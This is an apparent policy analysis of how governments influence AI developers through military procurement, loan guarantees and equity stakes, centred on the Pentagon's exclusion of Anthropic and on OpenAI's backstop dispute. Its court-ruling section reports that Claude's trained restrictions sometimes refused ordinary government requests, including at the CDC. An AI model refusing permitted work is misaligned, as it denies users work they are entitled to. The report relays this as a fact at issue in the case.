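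The designation's commercial effect went further than its legal one. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about it. One partner switched to a competing model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration. After the government won on appeal, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Their caution makes sense because the Pentagon can deny a company its next contract without explaining why.

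### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest act covered | to "otherwise subvert" a system | to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

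In California, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also found that it had denied the company a fair hearing and misused Section 3252, which Congress aimed at covert sabotage. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it did not trust the company. Lin found that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, though the law required him to. She wrote that the Pentagon remained free to buy from someone else but could not punish a critic in the name of national security.

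The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had ample grounds to worry that Claude might not perform when needed. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

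Much depended on the word "manipulate," which the majority read to mean simply arranging, operating or controlling something with skill. Under that reading, a supplier could count as a risk without hostile intent. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this turns a defense against spies into a way to coerce ordinary suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would now be a risk whenever it could enforce restrictions that the Pentagon found unreasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's debates point to a different kind of threat.

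The facts favor Anthropic. Lin examined the same two concerns and found little basis for them. The best-known refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation came from one executive's question to a software vendor. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

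The government's best argument, which does not depend on those incidents, is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not software suppliers, answer for how a country fights. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations." Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. No commander would want to make that call in the middle of an attack. Because contractors had built Claude into their own products, the Pentagon also could not remove it just by ending its own purchases.

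Anthropic's best reply is that the Pentagon could have solved this problem by changing suppliers. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch, and ordinary procurement rules already allow restrictions on subcontractors. The government would hardly have threatened to compel Anthropic's services a few days earlier, or kept negotiating with it a day later, if it considered the company a likely saboteur. In its petition for rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

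Together these arguments support the Pentagon's right to refuse Claude much better than its right to label Anthropic a danger. The difference matters to every developer, because a developer that is refused loses one contract, while the label also drives away its other customers.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It was still open as of November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so the exclusion under Section 4713 remained in force even though Anthropic had won in California. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because that court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

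### Does buying direct research?

The Pentagon has mostly bought adaptations of models that developers had already built for other customers. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national-security users, records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The 2025 agreements also concerned how to use frontier models in military work, and the Pentagon did not take over the developers' plans for new models.

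Anthropic's Mythos shows that a state may not need to direct research much to benefit from it. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, together with a program to use it for defensive cybersecurity, and briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use it. Within weeks, the NSA had begun deploying it, according to news reports that Lin cited. The NSA is part of the department that had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat a month earlier. Anthropic had not needed a military order to build a model with abilities that an intelligence service wanted.

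The conditions of a purchase can influence research. *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), by the economists Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, compares small companies that narrowly won US Air Force research awards with those that narrowly lost. In conventional competitions, the Air Force specified a technology, while in open ones it invited companies to propose anything that might be useful. Winning an open competition led to more patents, venture capital and military business outside the program. Winning a conventional one had none of these effects but made a company more likely to win further awards of the same kind, which suggests that narrow specifications can make small suppliers dependent on the state.

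The Pentagon's broad, commercial-first agreements look more like the open competitions. The largest developers are also far less likely than small companies to reorganize their research around an award. Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026 cost almost fifty times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

The "any lawful use" clause could change the models themselves, because developers enforce some of their limits through training. The D.C. Circuit majority counted the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the risk. A developer that wants military business now has a reason to train models that refuse less, even if no official asks it to change its research. If it used the same training for its public models, its pursuit of military business would also change the safeguards on those models.

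Employees may resist government contracts. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, after thousands of its staff protested. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Anthropic dispute as an apparent return to the same tensions. Employees of Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting the company. Losing researchers could cost a developer more than a $200 million contract would bring in.

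### Who sets the pace, and who bears the risk

Buying on this scale gives the government little direct influence on the pace of AI development. The developer still decides when to train and release a model. The Pentagon decides when to adopt it, and slow accreditation can delay military use without delaying research.

A developer that falls out with the government also still suffers a commercial loss, since its competitors get the sales. But procurement can make the commercial race more dangerous by rewarding the supplier that sets the fewest conditions on how its model is used. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and Hegseth had already told Anthropic that other vendors were available. If Amodei was right that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, a competitor with an equally unreliable model could gain business by allowing that use. Developers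 would be tempted to do this even if they all trained their models at the same speed, because the shortcut is in how a model is used.

Soldiers and civilians would bear most of the harm if a military model failed, while the developer's liability could be small. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from some lawsuits over defective designs when the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had warned of the dangers it knew about. A standard commercial model might not qualify, because the government did not specify its design. More detailed Pentagon specifications would strengthen a developer's claim to protection, which could weaken a financial reason for caution.

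A foreign government has less reason to respond when another state buys a finished model than when that state launches a program to build one. It may still make a similar purchase, particularly if it sees the model used in a war. The two militaries would then compete to adopt AI quickly, while companies would still set the pace at which models improve.

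## Subsidies and loan guarantees: the state as financier

Besides buying models a developer has already made, a government can help pay for what the developer has yet to build, which involves much larger sums. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) put the company's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, which is 7,000 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

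### Who pays, and when

The state pays a grant upfront or as the work reaches agreed stages, so it knows the cost in advance. With a tax credit, the company builds first and then subtracts part of the cost from its tax bill. Any company that meets the terms of the law can claim the credit, so officials do not choose who receives it.

A state can lend money at a lower interest rate than a private lender would charge. It can also guarantee a loan, which costs it nothing unless the borrower defaults, perhaps years after the officials who signed the guarantee have left. An implicit rescue promise rests on lenders' belief that the state would step in before it let the borrower collapse, without any contract.

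| Form | When the state pays | What taxpayers lose | What the state can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | At the start or in stages | The whole sum | Any terms the recipient will sign |
| Tax credit | After the company builds | Tax revenue | Only what the tax law lists |
| Cheap loan | At the start | The interest discount and any unpaid debt | Collateral, reports, limits on spending |
| Guarantee | On default | The unpaid debt, less any fees | A fee, collateral, supervision |
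| Implicit rescue promise | In a crisis | Whatever the rescue costs | Nothing in advance, perhaps a lot in the crisis |

A state can usually negotiate its best terms before it signs an agreement, although the US government reopened its deal with Intel after signing and took shares in place of promised grants. A state rescuing a company can demand almost anything, but by then the company has already taken its risks.

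Guarantees appeal to politicians partly because they look cheap in the budget. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* covers $1.9 trillion in planned loans and guarantees, most of them for mortgages. Under the official accounting rules, these would save the government $15.3 billion over their lifetime, but at market value they would cost it $51.9 billion. The official rules leave out the extra return that investors demand for loans that tend to fail when the whole economy does badly. Loans for AI data centers would probably carry a lot of this risk, since a slump in demand for AI would hit many borrowers at once.

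### Why a guarantee differs from a grant

Suppose a developer borrows 80 and can follow one of two plans. The safe plan yields 100 for certain. The fast plan yields 150 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4, for an average of 98, slightly less than the safe plan.

If lenders know the developer will follow the safe plan, they ask for 80 back, and the owners keep 20. If lenders know it will follow the fast plan, they ask for 120. They get 120 if the plan succeeds and 20 if it fails, which averages to the 80 they lent. The owners keep 30 if the plan succeeds and nothing if it fails, or 18 on average, so they choose the safe plan.

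With a full government guarantee, the lenders will get their money back whatever happens, so they ask for only 80 even for the fast plan. The owners now keep 70 if it succeeds, or 42 on average, so they switch to the fast plan. If it fails, the state has to cover the missing 60, which works out to 24 on average. The owners gain 22 from the switch and the state loses 24. The difference of 2 is how much worse the fast plan is overall.

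A grant of 24 would cost the state the same but would not change the plan. The developer would need to borrow only 56, and lenders would ask for 80 in repayment under the fast plan.

| Support | Owners' average, safe plan | Owners' average, fast plan | Owners choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 18 | Safe |
| Full guarantee | 20 | 42 | Fast |
| Grant of 24 | 44 | 42 | Safe |

The guarantee is worth something only to owners who gamble, while the grant is worth the same under either plan.

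The example assumes that lenders compete, care only about average returns and charge nothing for the time value of money, and that the state charges no fee for its guarantee. A fee of 24 for the fast plan and nothing for the safe one would leave the owners with 18 and 20 again, so a guarantee priced for risk does not encourage gambling.

Above all, the lenders must be able to see which plan the developer chooses. If they cannot, a developer that has promised the safe plan and borrowed at 80 can switch to the fast plan and expect 42. Lenders will foresee this and ask for 120 from the start. The safe plan cannot repay 120, so the owners take the fast plan with or without a guarantee. The guarantee then moves the loss to taxpayers without changing the developer's behavior. Lenders can watch a data center being built, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a developer had tested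 a model properly.

The expectation of a rescue works like a partial guarantee. If lenders thought a full rescue had a 50% chance, they would ask for 95 for the fast plan, and the owners would expect 33 from it. The state would have encouraged the gamble without signing an agreement, charging a fee or setting conditions.

### From financial risk to safety risk

A loan guarantee makes AI more dangerous only if the plan that is riskier for lenders is also more dangerous for the public. This would be true if a developer borrowed heavily to release a model before its competitors and cut testing short to meet the date. But if a developer gambled on a data center and the customers never arrived, the harm to the public would be financial.

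Sometimes one of the two risks is higher when the other is lower. A company that spends an extra year on an unproven way of making its models safer takes a financial risk to reduce a physical one. Another company could earn a steady income from a model that helps criminals.

Owners have a reason to accept too much danger even without a guarantee, because limited liability caps their losses. Suppose a company is worth 100 and a disaster would do 1,000 of harm. A shortcut that makes the disaster one percentage point more likely adds 10 to the expected harm but only 1 to the owners' expected loss. If they care only about money, they will take the shortcut for any gain above 1. A guarantee of the company's debts does not change this calculation, because it protects lenders and pays nothing to victims.

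A full loan guarantee could remove a check on an AI developer. When a company goes bankrupt after a disaster, people with claims for damages compete with its ordinary lenders for whatever is left, so those lenders have a reason to ask about precautions before they lend. With a full guarantee, they no longer need to ask, and the state has to ask instead.

Public money can also make a company more careful. Cheap credit raises the owners' expected future profits, so they have more to lose if the company fails. A developer close to bankruptcy might release an untested model to raise cash, and a public loan would relieve that pressure.

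The conditions attached to a grant or loan may matter more than the money. A state could hold back part of a grant until outside testers had examined a model, or lend money for computing that the developer must use for safety research. Public lenders do reshape projects through loan terms. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026), its officials rewrote utility loans that the Biden administration had considered, removing "intermittent energy sources" such as wind and solar. This also shows that a new government can reverse the conditions. A state that has lent heavily to a developer also has a financial reason not to block the model whose sales would repay the debt.

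### What happened when German banks lost their guarantee

The best evidence on whether guarantees encourage risk-taking comes from banking. Local governments in Germany own savings banks, and until 2001 the state guaranteed these banks' debts. Private competitors complained, and after a lawsuit the European Union ordered Germany to end the guarantees. Because the order came from outside Germany and was not a response to a banking crisis, it is easier to separate the effect of the guarantees from the effect of poor economic conditions.

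*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) compared savings bank loans before and after the banks' public guarantees ended, using the accounts of 87,702 business customers of 452 banks from 1996 to 2006. It measured each customer's financial health with a Z-score, which combines five accounting ratios and is higher for safer companies. After the guarantees ended, the average score rose by 7.5 percent because the banks stopped lending to their riskiest customers. The average loan shrank by 17.2 percent, and the remaining customers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest even though they were safer.

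German banks that had never had the guarantee did not become more cautious in the same period, and their borrowers' quality tended to decline. The savings banks that had benefited most from the guarantee changed the most. Investors also demanded higher yields on savings banks' bonds right after the announcement. These results fit the numerical example, in which lenders who can lose money make the borrower more careful.

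But *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reaches the opposite conclusion about the same reform. It also finds that the savings banks' borrowing costs rose, but attributes the rise to troubles at the larger regional banks in the same public network. Higher costs reduced the savings banks' future profits, and with less to lose they took more risk. Gropp and colleagues acknowledge that economic theory allows for both effects. Their study has the more direct measure because it follows the banks' own borrowers, but the disagreement is a good reason not to treat the 7.5 percent as settled.

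The study also mostly covers a transition period. The state still guaranteed many new debts until 2005, so the banks were largely reacting to a guarantee they expected to lose. The savings banks were also small, so their lenders could believe the state would let one fail. Gropp and colleagues note that very large banks might have remained "too big to fail" even without a formal guarantee. A frontier developer with a trillion dollars in commitments is more like those large banks than like a German savings bank.

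### A public lender's losses

The US Department of Energy has lent to technology companies since the late 2000s through an office that the Trump administration renamed the Office of Energy Dominance Financing. Tesla was an early borrower, as were the solar manufacturers Solyndra and Abound and the electric-car maker Fisker, all three of which went bankrupt. By 2014 the office had lost $780 million on failed startups and collected $810 million in interest, the Lincoln Daily News reported. It took three years after Solyndra's failure to break even.

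The program has done better since. The Department of Energy's *LPO Portfolio Performance Summary* reports losses of $1.03 billion, or 2.1 percent of the $49.0 billion paid out by September 2025. Borrowers had paid $6.2 billion in interest, though that figure does not subtract what the Treasury paid to borrow the money.

The loss rate is low partly because newer loans have had little time to fail. The Department of Energy's *Annual Portfolio Status Report Fiscal Year 2023* recorded the same $1.03 billion in losses, which was then 3.1 percent of a smaller total. The rate fell because the office lent another $16 billion. Repayment also does not prove that a project went well. The office helped finance two nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, which opened years late and billions of dollars over budget. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that the office needed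 to correct its guidance for reviewing applications. By then, the office's lending authority had grown to more than $400 billion.

The office's record shows that a state can lend to risky technology companies without losing much of its money. Nobody has compared its borrowers with similar companies that borrowed privately, so it is unclear whether the loans led them to take more risks. The office also spread its money over many projects, whereas a single default on the scale of OpenAI's plans could cost more than the office has ever lost.

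### The OpenAI backstop dispute

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House science office asking for Congress to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and parts for the power grid. The credit covers 35 percent of the cost, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). Lehane also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, but not for OpenAI's own data centers.

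Nine days later, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance chips for data centers. She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

Friar withdrew the word within hours and wrote that it had "muddied the point." David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, promised "no federal bailout for AI," according to ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers*. He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that the others would replace one that failed. The day after the interview, Altman wrote that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers" and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman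 Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He distinguished support for American chip factories from guarantees for OpenAI. Officials then said they were not considering a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

Warren was not reassured, and in a November 18 letter to Sacks and the head of the science office she warned that OpenAI might be tying itself so closely to the economy that the government would have to save it (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She asked whether officials had planned any "explicit or implicit backstop." She later wrote to Altman that Sacks had not answered by late January, and pointed out that Altman had turned down guarantees for OpenAI but not for the industry.

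Altman's denial was accurate about the October letter but left out a good deal. The tax credit that Lehane requested would have paid for part of OpenAI's data centers. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI had also proposed federal guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips in a September white paper, and this proposal was close to what Friar described. Warren, for her part, overstated her case. She wrote in November that OpenAI wanted guarantees under the Defense Production Act that could support its data centers, but Lehane had proposed using that law for grid equipment and raw materials.

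Sacks's argument works if one developer fails because its competitors are better. It is weaker if several fail together because demand for AI falls short, since nobody could then take over their debts. A promise not to rescue anyone is also harder to keep once a crisis begins.

### What has reached developers

By late 2026, the largest known guarantees behind developers' data centers came from their chip supplier, Nvidia. In July, The Wall Street Journal's *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing* (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026) reported that OpenAI hoped to lease a 10-gigawatt campus in southern Ohio. OpenAI was unprofitable and had no investment-grade credit rating, so the campus's builder could borrow more cheaply if Nvidia guaranteed the lease. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) noted that critics called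 the arrangement circular, because Nvidia would be backing a project that buys Nvidia's products.

In August, Nvidia announced a smaller guarantee of $105 billion. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment on the campus, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). The guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and computing equipment are in progress. Nvidia has also discussed guaranteeing billions in debt for a data center that Anthropic plans to use, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Backstop a Cloud Provider’s $45 Billion Anthropic Project*.

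Lenders confident of a federal rescue would not have needed Nvidia's promise, so the deal suggests that in the summer of 2026 they did not expect Washington to save OpenAI, or were not confident enough to lend cheaply. The deal also shows that a guarantor can set conditions. Nvidia demanded a commitment to its chips, and a government in the same position could have demanded security or safety testing.

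The federal government's main contribution to the Ohio campus was electricity. It controls the power supply, which Japan is funding under a trade deal, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide who would get the power. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also talked to him about the site. Allocating 10 gigawatts among competing developers can affect commercial competition more than most grants could.

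Public credit has mostly gone to the power system. The Energy Department has more than $250 billion in lending authority, and its loans include $26.5 billion for the utility Southern Company and $1 billion to restart a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Another $3 billion loan will pay for about 100 transmission projects (Patteson, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*, 2026). In June 2026 the department announced up to $17.5 billion in loans for parts for ten large reactors, citing demand from data centers. The utilities and the reactor maker Westinghouse are to add up to $5 billion, so their own money is also at risk. The reactors will not produce power until the mid-2030s, according to ABC News' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (2026), so they cannot power the training of current models.

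Some help involves no public money. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) uses "covert bailout" for looser rules, tax relief and protection from competition. It applies the term to a bill that the Senate passed in November to speed up permits, and to a decision by the Securities and Exchange Commission to exempt some data-center debt from its rules, which makes risky loans easier to resell. The term fits the permitting bill badly, because faster permits also help healthy companies and give creditors no guarantee.

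Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's most important example for safety is a White House request on November 12 that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. The administration presented the request as an update to old rules, while they argue that it protects developers whose models cause damage. If they are right, the request affects safety more directly than a loan guarantee, because it reduces what a developer pays when its precautions fail.

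### Effects on the race

A state that finances a developer but sets few conditions lets the developer decide how fast to move, although the financing can affect how much computing power the developer will have. A loan guarantee also increases what the owners gain from a successful gamble, so it makes shortcuts more attractive where moving faster is more dangerous. Taxpayers take on the lenders' losses, and the public still bears any harm that exceeds the company's value.

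Public finance is also more likely than a purchase to provoke a foreign government, because supporters often justify it by pointing to a rival. Lehane wrote that China added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 while the United States added 51, and he called for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. The director of the Energy Department's loan office lists "winning the global AI race" among its purposes. China also has state investment funds, and each government can use the other's spending to argue for more. But so far, most of the American money has gone to power plants and grids that would also serve homes and factories, and private companies still decide how quickly to train their models.

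## Equity stakes: the state as shareholder

Shares are attractive to a state that carries part of a company's risk because a shareholder's gain has no set limit, while a lender earns only the agreed interest. When the US government guaranteed Chrysler's debts, it also took warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. It later made a profit on them, as Jonathan Hillman recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

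### What a share gives its holder

A shareholder can profit from cash dividends or by selling the shares for more than they cost. Most shares also carry votes, which shareholders use to elect directors and approve mergers. The directors choose the chief executive and can see internal plans and test results, while ordinary shareholders see only what the company publishes. A contract can add to these rights or take them away.

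A state shareholder can use its votes to influence the release of a model only indirectly, by electing enough directors to overrule or replace the executives. A golden share works faster because it can carry a veto. The US government can use its golden share in U.S. Steel to veto the closure of production sites and certain other decisions, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A golden share in an AI developer could carry a veto over releasing a model or selling the company abroad, but in July 2026 it was unclear whether officials would ask for one.

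| Holding | Claim on profit | Votes | Board seats | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive stake (Intel) | In proportion to the stake | Pledged to the board, with exceptions | None | None |
| Golden share (U.S. Steel) | Little or none | Few or none | Depends on the terms | Over listed decisions |
| Half of the voting shares (the Sanders bill) | Half | Half | Yes | Over anything that needs a majority vote |
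| Wealth fund with capped votes (Kalash's proposal) | In proportion to the stake | Capped or suspended | None by default | None |

A state with exactly half of the votes could block a proposal but would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass its own. A public wealth fund is a type of owner and could hold any of the types of share in the table. Governments use such funds partly to keep the shares away from the ministries that regulate the companies or buy from them.

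### The Intel deal

By the summer of 2026, Hillman's team had counted 30 federal stakes announced since January 2025, together worth $26.7 billion. The most prominent is in Intel. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing that reports major company events, describes the agreement of August 22, 2025, under which the government would get up to 433.3 million shares in return for about $8.87 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was unpaid grant money under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, and $3.2 billion was for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. The average price per share was $20.47, below the market price, and the stake came to 9.9 percent of the company, according to Intel's press release.

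The government had already awarded Intel this money, subject to conditions, and in effect traded many of those conditions for shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 27 lists what the government gave up: project milestones, part of the cash flow above set thresholds, and workforce rules that went beyond the law. The government kept some limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries, doing research with certain foreign partners, and using the money for dividends or share buybacks.

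The government's stake of almost 10 percent in Intel gives it little control. It has no board seat and no right to inside information, and it must vote as Intel's board recommends unless a proposal would breach the agreement, damage Intel's relationship with the government, or stop Intel from meeting its obligations. This voting pledge strengthens Intel's management, because shareholders who want to replace the directors must now overcome the government's votes. If the government held shares in an AI developer on the same terms, it would back the directors in most votes but could oppose a proposal to end military work, even if the directors supported it.

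The government has a way to discourage Intel from giving up control of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, without holding a veto. If Intel's stake in the business falls below 51 percent within five years, a warrant lets the government buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. The warrant would then be worth $1.2 billion at a market price of $25 a share, or about $19 billion at $100, mostly at the expense of other shareholders. The higher Intel's share price, the more those shareholders would lose if the company gave up control of the foundry. A government could use a similar warrant to discourage an AI developer from selling its model weights abroad, without placing an official on its board.

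By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 percent, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Taxpayers may never see that gain in cash, because a large sale would push the price down and hurt the company the government wanted to support. The stake's legal basis is also uncertain. Intel warned investors that a court or Congress might void the deal, and plaintiffs in a lawsuit argue that the government needs permission from Congress to own part of a listed company.

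The government's stake in Intel is less passive in practice than on paper, since officials can promote the company without a vote or a board seat. Sebastian Mallaby, a co-host of the CFR podcast, described a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to include Intel when they needed chips.

### The proposals of 2026

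Intel was struggling and needed capital, whereas the leading AI developers can raise it privately. Proposals for public stakes in them therefore rest mostly on the argument that if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, the public should be among those owners.

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a policy paper on April 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would invest in AI developers and in companies that use their software. It would pass the gains to citizens, including those with no investments of their own, according to Quartz (2026). On July 2, the Financial Times reported that Altman had discussed giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI and wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share. The OpenAI stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's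 March valuation of $852 billion, Tom's Hardware calculated in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

President Trump had praised the idea on June 5, telling reporters that giving Americans "a partnership in this revolution" would be beautiful (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Later that month he said that a stake would make them rich (Hale 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). His advisers disagreed about how to structure the stakes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares in Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund (Semafor, *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes*). A single fund could vote its shares as a block, which would be harder if they were spread over millions of accounts.

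Senator Bernie Sanders published his bill on June 18. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, according to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one seat would go to an expert in AI safety, and no party could hold more than four seats. The commission would also place directors on company boards. These directors would pursue goals such as public safety and worker welfare even at the expense of profit, and shareholders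 could not sue them for doing so.

Of these proposals, only the Sanders bill aims to change the pace of AI development. Americans must have the ability to "slow it down," Sanders said in his Senate office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. But the bill's payments to citizens could undermine this aim. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value a year, or about $350 billion if it were worth the estimated $7 trillion. Dividends are unlikely to cover that. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would pay none, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor that he did not expect normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time.

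Unless Congress found another way to fund the checks to the public, the fund would have to sell about a twentieth of its shares every year. Its holding would fall below half in the first year and to about 30 percent after ten, reducing the public's voting power.

Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, but the bill may still have influenced the industry. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* interprets OpenAI's 5 percent offer as a hedge against something much larger.

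### What Anthropic's listing changes

None of these proposals is known to have produced a government stake in a US frontier developer by December 2026. The Financial Times had described OpenAI's talks as conceptual. A source quoted in The Standard's *Trump administration and Anthropic have not discussed the government taking a stake* said the two had not discussed one. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. The government could pay for its Intel stake with money that Congress had already set aside for chips, but Axios expected a deal with AI developers to require a new law.

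Anthropic went public on November 19 and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). A government with the legal authority and the money can now buy shares without negotiating with the company. But a tenth of Anthropic would cost about $175 billion at that price, roughly twenty times the Intel deal, and the shares would carry no special rights.

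Buying ordinary shares in Anthropic would also give a state very little power, because the founders' single share outvotes all the ordinary shares combined on general matters. New stock cannot dilute the founders' share, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That share disappears only after the number of founders in the company that holds it, out of the original seven, has stayed below three for 90 days. A state that wants a say over Anthropic therefore has to negotiate for special rights or change the law.

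The Sanders bill would change the law and could give the government unusual voting power at Anthropic. The American Action Forum reads the tax as covering every class of shares. Taken literally, the tax would give the Treasury a duplicate of the founders' share and a duplicate of the share with which Anthropic's trust elects most of the directors. The government would then have as many votes as the founders in one kind of vote and as many as the trust in the other.

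Anthropic has also put about 5 percent of its shares in its own Public Benefit Fund. That is the same percentage as Altman's offer, but these shares carry almost no votes and do not go to the government.

### What a delay would cost the state

If the government delayed an OpenAI model and the company lost 10 percent of its $852 billion value, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion and a 50 percent stake about $43 billion. The federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year, so the smaller loss equals about five hours of its spending and the larger about two days. Either loss would exist only on paper unless the government planned to sell.

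The government also has a financial interest in AI companies without owning any shares, because it taxes corporate profits at 21 percent. If OpenAI, worth $852 billion to its shareholders, paid that rate on all its future profits, those taxes would be worth about $226 billion to the Treasury. The same delay would cost the Treasury about $23 billion in future taxes, more than five times the loss on a 5 percent stake. Many companies pay less than the full rate, but the comparison suggests that a small shareholding would add little to the government's existing incentive.

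If the state owned half of the industry through a $7 trillion fund, a 10 percent fall would cost the fund $700 billion and reduce the annual payment by about $100 a person. Voters would notice and might blame the official who had delayed a model.

The state's financial incentives also depend on whether it owns shares in one developer or in all of them. If it owned equal stakes in every developer, delaying one model would cost the state less, because many customers would move to another company it partly owned. If it owned shares only in OpenAI, it would bear its full share of the loss from an OpenAI delay and would profit from delaying OpenAI's competitors.

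With a 5 percent stake, political credit probably matters more than money. The Treasury owns the shares, but the president can take credit for their price. Trump said that he "should be a stockbroker" and pointed to Intel, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*. A president who has boasted about a rising share price will be embarrassed to approve a decision that lowers it, however small the stake. So far the evidence comes mainly from Intel, which Lutnick also had a strategic reason to help because it is an American alternative to Taiwan's chip factories. He might have made the same calls if the government had owned no shares.

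### Owner and regulator

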